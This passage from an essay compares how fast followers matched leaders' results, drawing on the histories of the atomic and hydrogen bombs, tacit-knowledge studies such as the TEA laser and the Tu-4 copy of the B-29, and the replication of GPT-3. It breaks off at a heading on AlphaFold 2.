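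China's success is hard to explain, since Mao's government was poor, isolated and prone to interfering. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his scientists from political campaigns and delivered the bomb three years ahead of the original target. He argues that if Nie had only met the target, the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, would have delayed the bomb by about another decade. That seems too strong, because China tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the upheaval.

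One rival explanation is that other countries got better at obstructing new projects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, just when the record changes. Hymans answers that its inspections were feeble until the early 1990s, and that inspectors and Western intelligence services missed Iraq's large project until after the Gulf War. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, also doubts that technical barriers can hold states back much longer. He studied the gas centrifuge, which became the usual machine for enriching uranium. According to LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of his work, 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Export controls still delayed them, because they had to develop the equipment and solve its problems themselves. Controls could therefore explain some of the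 extra years more easily than the failures.

A shortage of money doesn't explain much either. The states that failed had a higher average income per person at the start than those that succeeded. But a state can have money and still lack factories and technicians. Gaurav Kampani makes this point about Iraq in his review of Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). He says that Saddam Hussein largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they achieved little. He blames a weak industrial base and the project's chief scientist, who ran it autocratically and stopped his staff from talking to one another. He also asks why the same regime managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

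Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, thinks that Hymans dismissed urgency too quickly. The Americans were fighting the largest war in history, while Brazil's need for a bomb faded as its relations with its neighbours improved. Fuhrmann adds that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest project even though it was a neopatrimonial state. Hymans replied that he had compared only states that were already committed, and that a leader's enthusiasm can do harm as well as good. He also wrote that institutions create tendencies that an exceptional manager can overcome.

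That reply makes his theory hard to test, because whenever a badly governed state succeeds, it may turn out to have had a good manager. Industry, institutions and urgency also tended to decline together across the 17 cases, so nobody can say how many years of delay each decline caused. But a rival's success could not supply any of the three. Knowing that the bomb worked would not have given a government in 1975 more engineers or stopped it from bullying the ones it had.

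### Five hydrogen bombs

The hydrogen bomb allows a closer comparison, because the five states that built one had all mastered the fission bomb first. A hydrogen bomb draws energy from the fusion of light nuclei and needs a fission bomb to set it off. All five states ended up with a two-stage design, which can be made far more powerful than a fission bomb.

| State | First fission test | First successful full-scale two-stage test | Interval |
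|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Some of these dates depend on what one counts. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and had a yield equivalent to almost half a million tons of TNT. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, note that American experts almost always add that it was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, a habit they trace partly to national pride. If that test counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet interval shrinks to just under four years.

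Britain tested a two-stage bomb on 15 May 1957. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* describes how Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, congratulated the weapon's makers before they had finished analysing the samples. The press hailed Britain's first hydrogen bomb, but according to Wikipedia's *Operation Grapple* (2024) the test failed. Britain did not succeed until six months later, so other governments had heard about a British hydrogen bomb before the country had made one work.

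The American hydrogen device of 1952 was a bulky prototype that no aircraft could have delivered. The Soviet Union, though the follower, was first to drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft, in November 1955 (Wellerstein, 2014, *Sakharov's turning point*). The Americans did not do so until May 1956.

Counting a smaller two-stage test in December 1966 would shorten China's interval to two years and two months. China was the quickest whichever dates are used. France was the slowest, unless the American interval is measured to the first air-dropped test, which would make the United States the slowest.

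Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible can't explain the differences between the British, French and Chinese intervals. The Americans had no rival's success to learn from, but the other three had this knowledge for almost all of their intervals, since Britain tested its first fission bomb only four weeks before the American hydrogen test. France still took more than three times as long as China. The knowledge may nevertheless have shortened all three intervals.

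The differences shrink when the time is measured from the decision to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman publicly committed the United States to the bomb on 31 January 1950, two years and nine months before the test. Britain began its programme in 1954 and needed a little over three years. France gave the work official support only in 1966 and needed about two. China's interval is misleadingly short because its physicists had begun theoretical work by the end of 1960, almost four years before the country's first fission test. Counted from then, China took more than six years.

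### An idea that did not work

The Americans spent most of their seven years on the wrong approach to the hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the work back to early 1942, when some physicists thought the fission bomb would be so simple that they could concentrate on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1944 the physicist Edward Teller told Washington that a hydrogen bomb would probably be feasible a relatively short time after the first fission bomb, with about 100 scientists and technicians. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, said in May 1945 that it would take at least three years.

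Both men were relying on Teller's scheme, the "classical Super". For *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained a secret history that Hans Bethe had written for the US government in 1952. It said that calculations in 1950, within months of Truman's announcement, had shown "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program" to be wrong. Early in 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought Teller a different idea, which Teller modified into a design that would work. The test followed less than two years later.

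Soviet spies had reported the wrong idea. According to Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997), reports on an American superbomb began to reach Moscow in 1945, and that September they included specific features of Teller's scheme. In November, on Beria's orders, a Soviet physicist went to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, who had just returned from the United States. Bohr said he believed a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". The project's directors did not ignore the reports, but his answer strengthened their view that the fission bomb should come first. In June 1946 a small group under Yakov Zeldovich began theoretical work on an approach much like Teller's.

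According to *The Soviets' Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb*, the Soviets concluded in 1953 that this approach was a dead end, about three years after the Americans had. Bethe had hoped for something like this in 1952, when he wrote that the Russians would have wasted a great deal of effort if they were following what Fuchs had told them.

The spies had told Moscow what the Americans were trying, but this did not establish what worked. A report of a rival's plans becomes route knowledge only once the plans succeed. Until then, the follower may copy the leader's mistakes, wrongly believing that someone else has already checked the plans.

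Hirsch and Mathews exaggerate when they call the hydrogen secrets that Fuchs knew "worse than worthless". Goncharov says the reports of 1945 gave Soviet physicists useful data three and a half years before anyone published such data. He also regards a proposal that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann made in 1946 as a forerunner of the design that eventually worked. Nobody recognised its importance for another five years. The dead end did not hold up all Soviet work either, since the bomb of August 1953 came from a different line of research under Andrei Sakharov.

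### Did the fallout give the secret away?

The Soviet two-stage bomb came three years after the American one. Bethe called Teller's contribution a stroke of genius that does not occur in the normal development of ideas. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how, if Bethe was right, several Soviet physicists had the same idea at the same time, three years later.

Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviets got the key idea for their hydrogen bomb from the American test of 1952. The explosion threw debris high into the atmosphere, where winds carried it around the world. Hirsch and Mathews argue that a competent laboratory could have worked out from a sample what had made the bomb succeed.

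Some well-placed people had feared this before the test. Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone it. He knew what debris could reveal because he had headed the panel that reviewed the evidence from the first Soviet fission bomb. The Americans had learned from that evidence what type of bomb it was and something about how the Soviets had made it. Oppenheimer said later that he and his fellow advisers had expected the Soviet Union to "get a lot of information out of it". Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he would expect a laboratory to need about three years to study the debris and then build a bomb. He also said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris from the Soviet test of November 1955, which the Americans had shared with them.

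The Soviet Union could therefore have learned from the fallout, but Hirsch and Mathews admitted in 1990 that they did not know whether it had.

Soviet scientists are unlikely to have learned much from the radioactive dust of the 1952 test. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, February 1955), a top-secret Soviet report that later became public, dates the first comprehensive Soviet study of such dust to between March and June 1954. The only sample it mentions from the 1952 test was collected in March 1953, more than four months after the explosion, and had about a hundredth of the radioactivity that the report says a thorough analysis required.

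The 1954 study was a large effort to analyse a new series of American tests. Aircraft flew some 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China to collect dust, but the samples were much weaker than the scientists had expected. The scientists concluded that the American bombs had used fusion and resembled the Soviet bomb of August 1953. But the American bombs had two stages, unlike the Soviet one. The analysts had either missed this important difference or not been looking for it.

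The dates also support this. Soviet designers had their crucial idea in 1954, before Kurchatov's laboratory finished its report. Someone may have passed them an early hint from that spring's samples, but the report's conclusion gives little reason to think the samples yielded one.

The claim that British scientists learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb from Soviet test debris also has a problem. In January 1955, ten months before that test, Winston Churchill told President Eisenhower that his experts were confident they had the secret. They may have been overconfident, as the failure of May 1957 suggests, and the debris may have helped them choose between ideas they already had. Access to debris does not predict how fast the other states moved, either. Bethe thought France was slow partly because it collected fallout on the ground and got none from the Americans, but he said he could not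 explain China's speed.

Another theory, from Reed and Stillman, is that a spy at Los Alamos took the idea for the hydrogen bomb to Moscow. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports that historians consider the case sketchy but worth investigating.

The 1952 test may also have helped Soviet physicists simply by showing that such a powerful bomb was possible, without any information from fallout or spies. Bethe wrote that the disappointing calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to abandon the hydrogen bomb. When Soviet physicists reached the same dead end, they already knew that the Americans had set off an explosion of ten megatons or more, about twenty times the size of their own best effort, so they had good reason to look for another approach instead of giving up. But nobody can show that the Soviet Union would otherwise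 have stopped, and with the Americans ahead it would have been under pressure to continue anyway.

### A hint to the French

France knew, as other countries did, that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but made no use of that knowledge for years. According to *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008), the military and the government gave the research little support before 1966. Pierre Billaud was a leading member of the project, so the account is first-hand but may be biased.

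In April 1967 one of his colleagues, Michel Carayol, wrote a brief report proposing an arrangement equivalent to Teller and Ulam's. He had worked it out for himself, with help from calculations by others in the project. The project's leaders did not see the value of his proposal and went on considering alternatives.

Meanwhile, Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, approached the French military attaché at embassy parties in London in early 1967. Later that year he is said to have passed on enough for the French to recognise that Carayol's proposal was right. People who attended a meeting on 19 September gave Billaud their recollections of it. France tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968, 16 months after Carayol's report and 11 months after the meeting.

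The affair became public in 1996, when the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* ran an article titled "How France Stole the Secret of the H-Bomb". Billaud thought the title sensational and published his own version that December, identifying the English source. The two versions differ over who deserves the credit, but in both, a foreigner helped.

If Billaud is right, the hint contained almost no know-how. The French already had fission weapons, the materials and a written proposal. They lacked a reason to back that proposal over the others, and someone who had built a working hydrogen bomb gave them one in a few words. This was route knowledge, and it helped so much because everything else was in place. It would have been useless to a programme without the rest, such as Libya's.

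Nobody has a good figure for the time the hint saved. Carayol's report had been neglected for about five months when the meeting took place. If the leaders would have accepted it by the end of the year anyway, the hint saved a few months. If they would first have built and tested one of the alternatives, it could have saved a year or more. Billaud says only that the hint hastened the success.

Political pressure on the French programme was growing in the same months. China tested its hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first fission bomb. French physicists learned nothing new about feasibility from the test, and their government had never doubted that a hydrogen bomb would work, but a rival's success again made the government keener to have one. The test embarrassed President Charles de Gaulle. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, quotes him asking an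 administrator whether France was "going to be the only one" of the five nuclear powers without a hydrogen bomb.

Carayol's report also casts doubt on Bethe's view that it would take a remarkable coincidence for anyone else to hit on the idea. Howard Morland, an American journalist without extensive scientific training, later came close to it as well, after two years of reading public sources and talking to people in the field, though he had many more clues than Carayol. A magazine published his account of how the hydrogen bomb worked in 1979, after the US government had failed to stop it in court. Wellerstein observes that no further state built a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. Anyone could now read roughly how the bomb worked, but a government that wanted one still needed fission weapons, materials and a large nuclear industry with experienced people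 to run it.

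## Why is knowing the facts often not enough to build the thing?

Most readers of Howard Morland's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb lacked the factories, materials and skill to build one. Skill is the hardest of these to measure, because people who have it often can't say what it consists of.

The modern idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, quotes his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's best-known example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of the lean and the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard this rule, and nobody could ride by consciously applying it. Polanyi also remembered watching a new machine in Hungary for blowing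 light bulbs. It went a year without producing a flawless bulb, although an identical machine was working well in Germany.

Polanyi had a political reason for stressing such cases. According to Dennis, he feared that governments would take control of research and argued that a state could never possess knowledge this personal. His examples show that tacit knowledge exists, but they don't show how much time a follower usually loses by lacking it.

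Tacit knowledge can also be spread across a group. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, uses the example of heart surgery. The surgeon and the anaesthetist each know about the other's skills but don't have them, and both depend on equipment that neither could make. Nelson also doubts that any small group at Boeing knows how to produce a modern aircraft in all its essential details. According to Taber's (2013) review of a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, Collins locates an important form of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals. A follower who hires one experienced engineer therefore gets only the part of the knowledge that engineer has.

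### A laser that nobody built from the instructions

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by running them at higher pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory succeeded early in 1968, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, and kept the laser secret for two years. Most British researchers learned of it in January 1970 from a short note in *New Scientist*, which contained little more than the news that someone had succeeded.

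In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building the TEA laser reached Britain. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and, later, researchers at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins mapped twelve transfers of useful information, and four involved people moving for a long period. Twice, researchers tried to learn from someone who had all the details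 but had never built the laser, and both times they failed.

Laboratories deliberately left some details out of their written reports. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article gives enough to show you have done it, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories welcomed visitors and answered their questions but volunteered nothing. Such secrecy would have held followers back even if every detail had been easy to write down.

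The builders could not pass on other details because they didn't know those details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had meanwhile filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing the fact that rough electrodes worked could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

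In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins says that people who tried to build the laser from its circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram showed the right connections, but circuit diagrams don't normally show wire length.

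A builder who noticed that instruction mattered could have written it in one sentence. Some knowledge that seems tacit has therefore only gone unnoticed, and it can become explicit as a field matures. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and lists of part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow the article but still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Two Canadian firms were also starting to sell the laser ready-made.

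Collins admits that he chose a field that suited his argument unusually well because it was new and experimental. He also accepts that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The missing details were evidently not much of an obstacle for laboratories as strong as those.

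The delay was much longer for a measurement of sapphire crystals. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts that Russian physicists claimed to have measured a property of the crystals with a precision that researchers elsewhere thought impossible, and that Western laboratories could not reproduce the result for some twenty years. A Glasgow group succeeded only after it visited Moscow and a Russian visited Glasgow. The Russian technique included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact way to do this was too subtle to describe. However, the Western laboratories also doubted the claim, so for much of that time they lacked convincing evidence that the measurement was possible, as well as the skill to make it. *A little knowledge* calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

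### Not knowing which details matter

Management researchers call the problem with the electrodes *causal ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about which of an organisation's practices produce its results. Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt argued in 1982 that causal ambiguity can protect a successful firm from imitation even when rivals are free to enter the market. Almirall and Tucci point to later research showing that the successful firm is often unsure too, so it could not publish complete instructions even if it wanted to.

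The damage depends on how closely the practices depend on one another. Suppose a process has 20 steps, and a copier has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If each step contributes separately to the result, the copier will on average achieve 95% of the original's performance. If a single mistake ruins everything, the chance that the copy works is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With 100 steps the chance falls below 1%. The copier can correct its mistakes if it can test each step separately, but if it sees only that the finished product has failed, it doesn't know which steps went wrong.

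Jan Rivkin, an economist at Harvard Business School, found in simulations that the leader's advantage over rivals is greatest at moderate complexity. Rivals can work out a simple process, and even the leader has trouble repeating its success with an extremely complex one. The leader can repeat its success with a moderately complex process, but rivals can't infer the process from outside.

Know-how can be hard to transfer even when nobody is keeping it secret. Gabriel Szulanski studied 122 attempts to transfer good practices within eight companies, where both sides nominally wanted the transfer to work. He found that the main obstacles were causal ambiguity (uncertainty about why a practice works), the recipient's limited ability to absorb new knowledge, and difficult relations between the two units. The chip maker Intel dealt with the ambiguity through a policy called "Copy Exactly", which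 required a new factory to reproduce the original down to details that nobody had shown to matter. A rival has much less opportunity to copy a factory this way.

### Can a country forget how to make a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the skill to make one might vanish. Later designers would then have to reinvent the weapon, even with the old documents. The version of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories.

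The designers described a long apprenticeship, in which a newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but could not get the knowledge onto paper. Their computer programs left out important parts of the physics, so the designers needed judgement to decide when to trust them. They considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured figure.

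Judgement mattered in manufacturing too. Factories regularly found small nicks and scratches on components and asked the laboratories whether they mattered. In the late 1980s designers at the Livermore laboratory in California dealt with 150 to 200 such queries a month for each type of weapon.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the early plans for Los Alamos with the work it took. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was practical engineering that the physicists had assumed would be simple.

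The most direct evidence that skill can fade comes from a three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958. Interviewees recalled that as senior staff left, younger designers came to trust their calculations too much. When testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. This may show that judgement had worsened within three years, though the older designers might have made the same mistake.

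MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that many of the designers they interviewed opposed a permanent ban on testing, and so had a reason to say that nobody could replace their experience. They reply that the minority who favoured a ban said much the same, as did computer specialists who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that most of the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, which leave little room for error compared with simpler bombs.

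Every foreign programme also seems to have succeeded at its first test. If design depended heavily on judgement that only testing can teach, some of those tests should have failed. Livermore's first two tests did fail, in 1953, although its staff had access to the Los Alamos documents. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a proven bomb, so its failures are weak evidence about copying.

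Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin, two physicists with long experience of nuclear weapons, also disagreed with the laboratories. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Kidder proposed in 1992 that the United States stop testing and replace ageing weapons with identical copies. Garwin joined him in criticising the laboratories' appeal to expert judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees doubted that identical copies were possible. They said that the documents had never been exact enough, that batches of material vary, and that suppliers go out of business. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so no test has settled the disagreement.

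Even if the skill did vanish, know-what would probably survive. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child who sees an older sister ride a bicycle. Watching doesn't teach the child to ride, but after a few falls the child won't conclude that riding is impossible. People reinventing the bomb would likewise know that their failures didn't mean it couldn't be built. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) therefore treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme for good, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

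Dennis concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". He expects a programme without that knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official's remark that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis's example of the delay is Pakistan, which reportedly received a proven design from China but still needed several years to master an important part of it.

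### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began testing whether people without secret information could design a nuclear weapon. It assigned David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The "Nth country" in the project's name meant whichever state might next acquire the bomb.

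The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has released about the experiment. The physicists could use public literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

Livermore had expected the work to take a year. It took about three, some of it part-time, and the official report puts the total effort at "three man years". The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966 and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They built nothing, but experienced weapons designers judged that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion of about the same order as Hiroshima's. The physicists could have finished much sooner with a simpler type of bomb, but they chose a harder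 one partly because it was more interesting.

They said they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos, "knowing that a bomb could be built" and having the large literature on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics that had appeared since 1945. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage helped, because no comparable team worked without that knowledge or without the literature. The three men also weren't typical. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, ranked them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

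Their success is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings. The physicists could assume that their imaginary country had factories for explosives and components. It also needed a reactor and processing plants, which the report priced at about $60 million, and several hundred people to run them. The physicists never had to find out why a casting had cracked or whether a scratched part was still usable, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is used in such work. The sociologists' evidence about design comes mainly from advanced weapons, while the physicists were designing a basic one.

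A real country would also have had no committee to assess its design. Dobson and Selden believed their design would work, but they did not know until people who had built bombs told them. A government with the same drawings would have had to spend years making the material before it could find out from a test.

Frank drew a similar distinction, saying that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that most technical people thought it much harder to transfer "knowledge and understanding". So the experiment is good evidence that a small, able team can design a basic bomb from public sources in about three years, but not of how long the team's country would then need to make one.

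### Britain's bomb, written down from memory

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946, and the scientists had to leave their written records behind. When Britain began its own project in 1947, they helped compile a manual from memory, which they hoped would let them copy the American bomb without repeating all the work. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because he had memorised a great deal to pass to the Soviet Union.

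The British tested their bomb in October 1952, five years after they started, while the American original had taken three. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the British veterans of the American project could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none of them had seen every stage of the work. They often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. They had only a sketchy knowledge of how to work plutonium, and they had to repeat experiments because they had left the numerical results in America. Some cast parts shrank unevenly, and the team never found a way to prevent it.

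The team also did not end up with a copy of the original design. William Penney, the project's leader, reluctantly changed it in 1950 because he thought the original would be unsafe as the Royal Air Force meant to use it, and the team changed it again the following year. An early plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff to do all the research on atomic energy. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, including over 1,000 on the weapon.

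A lack of skill explains only part of the five years. Britain spent less than the United States on making the nuclear material, and other government departments were slow to release skilled staff. The Soviet Union had no veterans of Los Alamos but took a year less, thanks to Stalin's crash programme. Even so, Khariton said Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments. When he first requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number.

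### A bomber with the original in the hangar

The Soviet Union had much more information when it copied the American B-29 bomber. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to make an exact copy. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and measured its pieces, flew another, and kept the third as a reference. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

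| The copy | What the copiers had | Time for the copy | Time for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet fission bomb | A spy's detailed description | 4 years | 3 years |
| British fission bomb | Veterans of Los Alamos and a manual written from memory | 5 years | 3 years |
| Tu-4 bomber | Three intact aircraft | Just under 2 years to first flight | About 2 years to first flight |

Soviet engineers took nearly as long to copy the B-29 as Boeing had taken to go from contract to first flight. They already had the design, but a finished aircraft does not show how its materials were made. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres, so the exact thicknesses were not available. A slightly thinner sheet might be too weak, and a slightly thicker one would add weight across the whole aircraft. The engineers had to recalculate the strength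 of the structure, which meant working out why Boeing had chosen each thickness. Hundreds of factories and institutes also had to supply materials, instruments and electronics that Soviet industry had not made before.

Stalin's demand for an exact copy was a crude answer to causal ambiguity. Engineers who don't know which details matter can reduce the risk by changing none of them, though they also reproduce some useless ones. But Tupolev did not copy everything. The Tu-4 used Soviet guns and a Soviet engine, whose makers had developed it from American engines they had built under licence since the 1930s.

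The copy worked partly because the Soviet Union already had an aircraft industry with skilled designers and metalworkers, and the captured bombers supplied what it lacked. We can't tell from the two-year figure how much time the copying saved, because Tupolev had been designing a comparable bomber of his own and nobody knows when it would have been ready.

### Has copying become harder?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. Modern weapons have far more components than earlier ones, and those components interact in more ways, so a small error in one place can cause a failure somewhere else. Makers learn to prevent such failures through long experience, and much of what they learn stays within their teams and is never written down. General industrial skills also help less than they once did, because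 the hardest parts have few civilian equivalents. Stealing the design files therefore helps a rival less than the number of files suggests.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, entered service in December 1906. Germany's first comparable ship entered service in October 1909, less than three years later. The American F-22, a fighter designed to be hard to detect by radar, entered service in 2005. China's nearest counterpart, the J-20, followed about twelve years later, despite extensive Chinese spying on American aircraft programmes. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in important respects.

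One reply is that Germany started much closer to the leader than China did. Germany's industry was about as advanced as Britain's, and its naval designers had been considering ships like *Dreadnought* before it appeared. China's aircraft industry was decades behind when the American programme began. Two cases can't show how much of China's longer lag came from the complexity of the weapon and how much from China's weaker starting position.

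Others may object that matching the leader's weapon is the wrong test. A country that wants to keep American fighters away from its coast might use missiles, which can be easier to build than an equivalent fighter. A late copy can also matter. By most estimates, China has now built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s.

Technology can also become easier to copy as it ages. Dennis's example is PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine that automates most of the process. Still, equipment doesn't remove the need for skill entirely. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear programme, but MacKenzie and Spinardi say a lack of skilled people still held the programme back, though Hymans would put more of the blame on its management.

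Jet engines are the best evidence for Gilli and Gilli's argument. China had owned Russian fighter engines since the early 1990s and could take them apart, but it still had to put Russian engines in its first J-20s some twenty years later. By contrast, the Soviet Union, which also had the original in hand, had matched the B-29 within two years of starting. China's engineers could measure every part of an engine, but they could not learn from the measurements how to make turbine blades that would survive the heat for thousands of hours.

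## How quickly do AI developers match results whose methods are withheld?

AI developers have often matched one another's results within months, while the bomb programmes, which had to obtain uranium, took years. A follower in AI needs computing chips, data, software and people who can train large models, and the companies closest behind the leader already have much of this.

Followers tend to learn more than the fact that another developer succeeded. A developer that keeps its training method secret often still describes the general approach in a paper, a talk or a blog post. This makes it hard to find a case in which a follower knew only that the result was possible.

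### GPT-3 and its followers

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor. The paper described the model's design and training data, but OpenAI withheld the weights (the final values of the parameters) and its training software.

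Ben Cottier traced what other organisations did after the GPT-3 paper in Rethink Priorities' 2022 case studies, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication, after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips.

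Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power. They lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 are very useful and improve predictably with size. The GPT-3 paper supplied this know-what. Most other organisations mainly lacked computing power and, after that, expertise, so the paper helped them less.

His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. To get there, he first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than experts would have expected. The trend in computing power pointed to a delay of about 25 months. Allowing for models that run well ahead of the trend cut this to 2 months, and one researcher's offhand remark suggested 12. He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

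0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the figure to six, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3's size had not surprised her. The wide interval is appropriate because he knew almost nothing about either company's internal plans.

DeepMind had already started scaling up language models when GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues began this work soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Irving had come from OpenAI, and he did not specify whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or earlier inside knowledge.

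The lag between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which dates one compares. DeepMind finished training Gopher 7 months after the GPT-3 paper came out and published the Gopher paper 19 months after it, in December 2021. Cottier thinks OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put 14 months between the two trained models.

Meta's 23 months are an even poorer measure of how hard the work was. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, and Meta published about four months after training ended. Meta had therefore known for some 16 months that GPT-3 worked before it began its replication. Waiting made the job much cheaper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing, including trial and error, and had a core team of 25. Meta spent about $6 million and had a team of 11, thanks to better chips and software that others had released in the meantime.

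Meta's engineers still had plenty to work out for themselves, including how to keep a thousand chips running, which the GPT-3 paper did not explain. *OPT* (2022), by Zhang, Roller and colleagues, reports that hardware failures forced the team to restart the training by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines over two months.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

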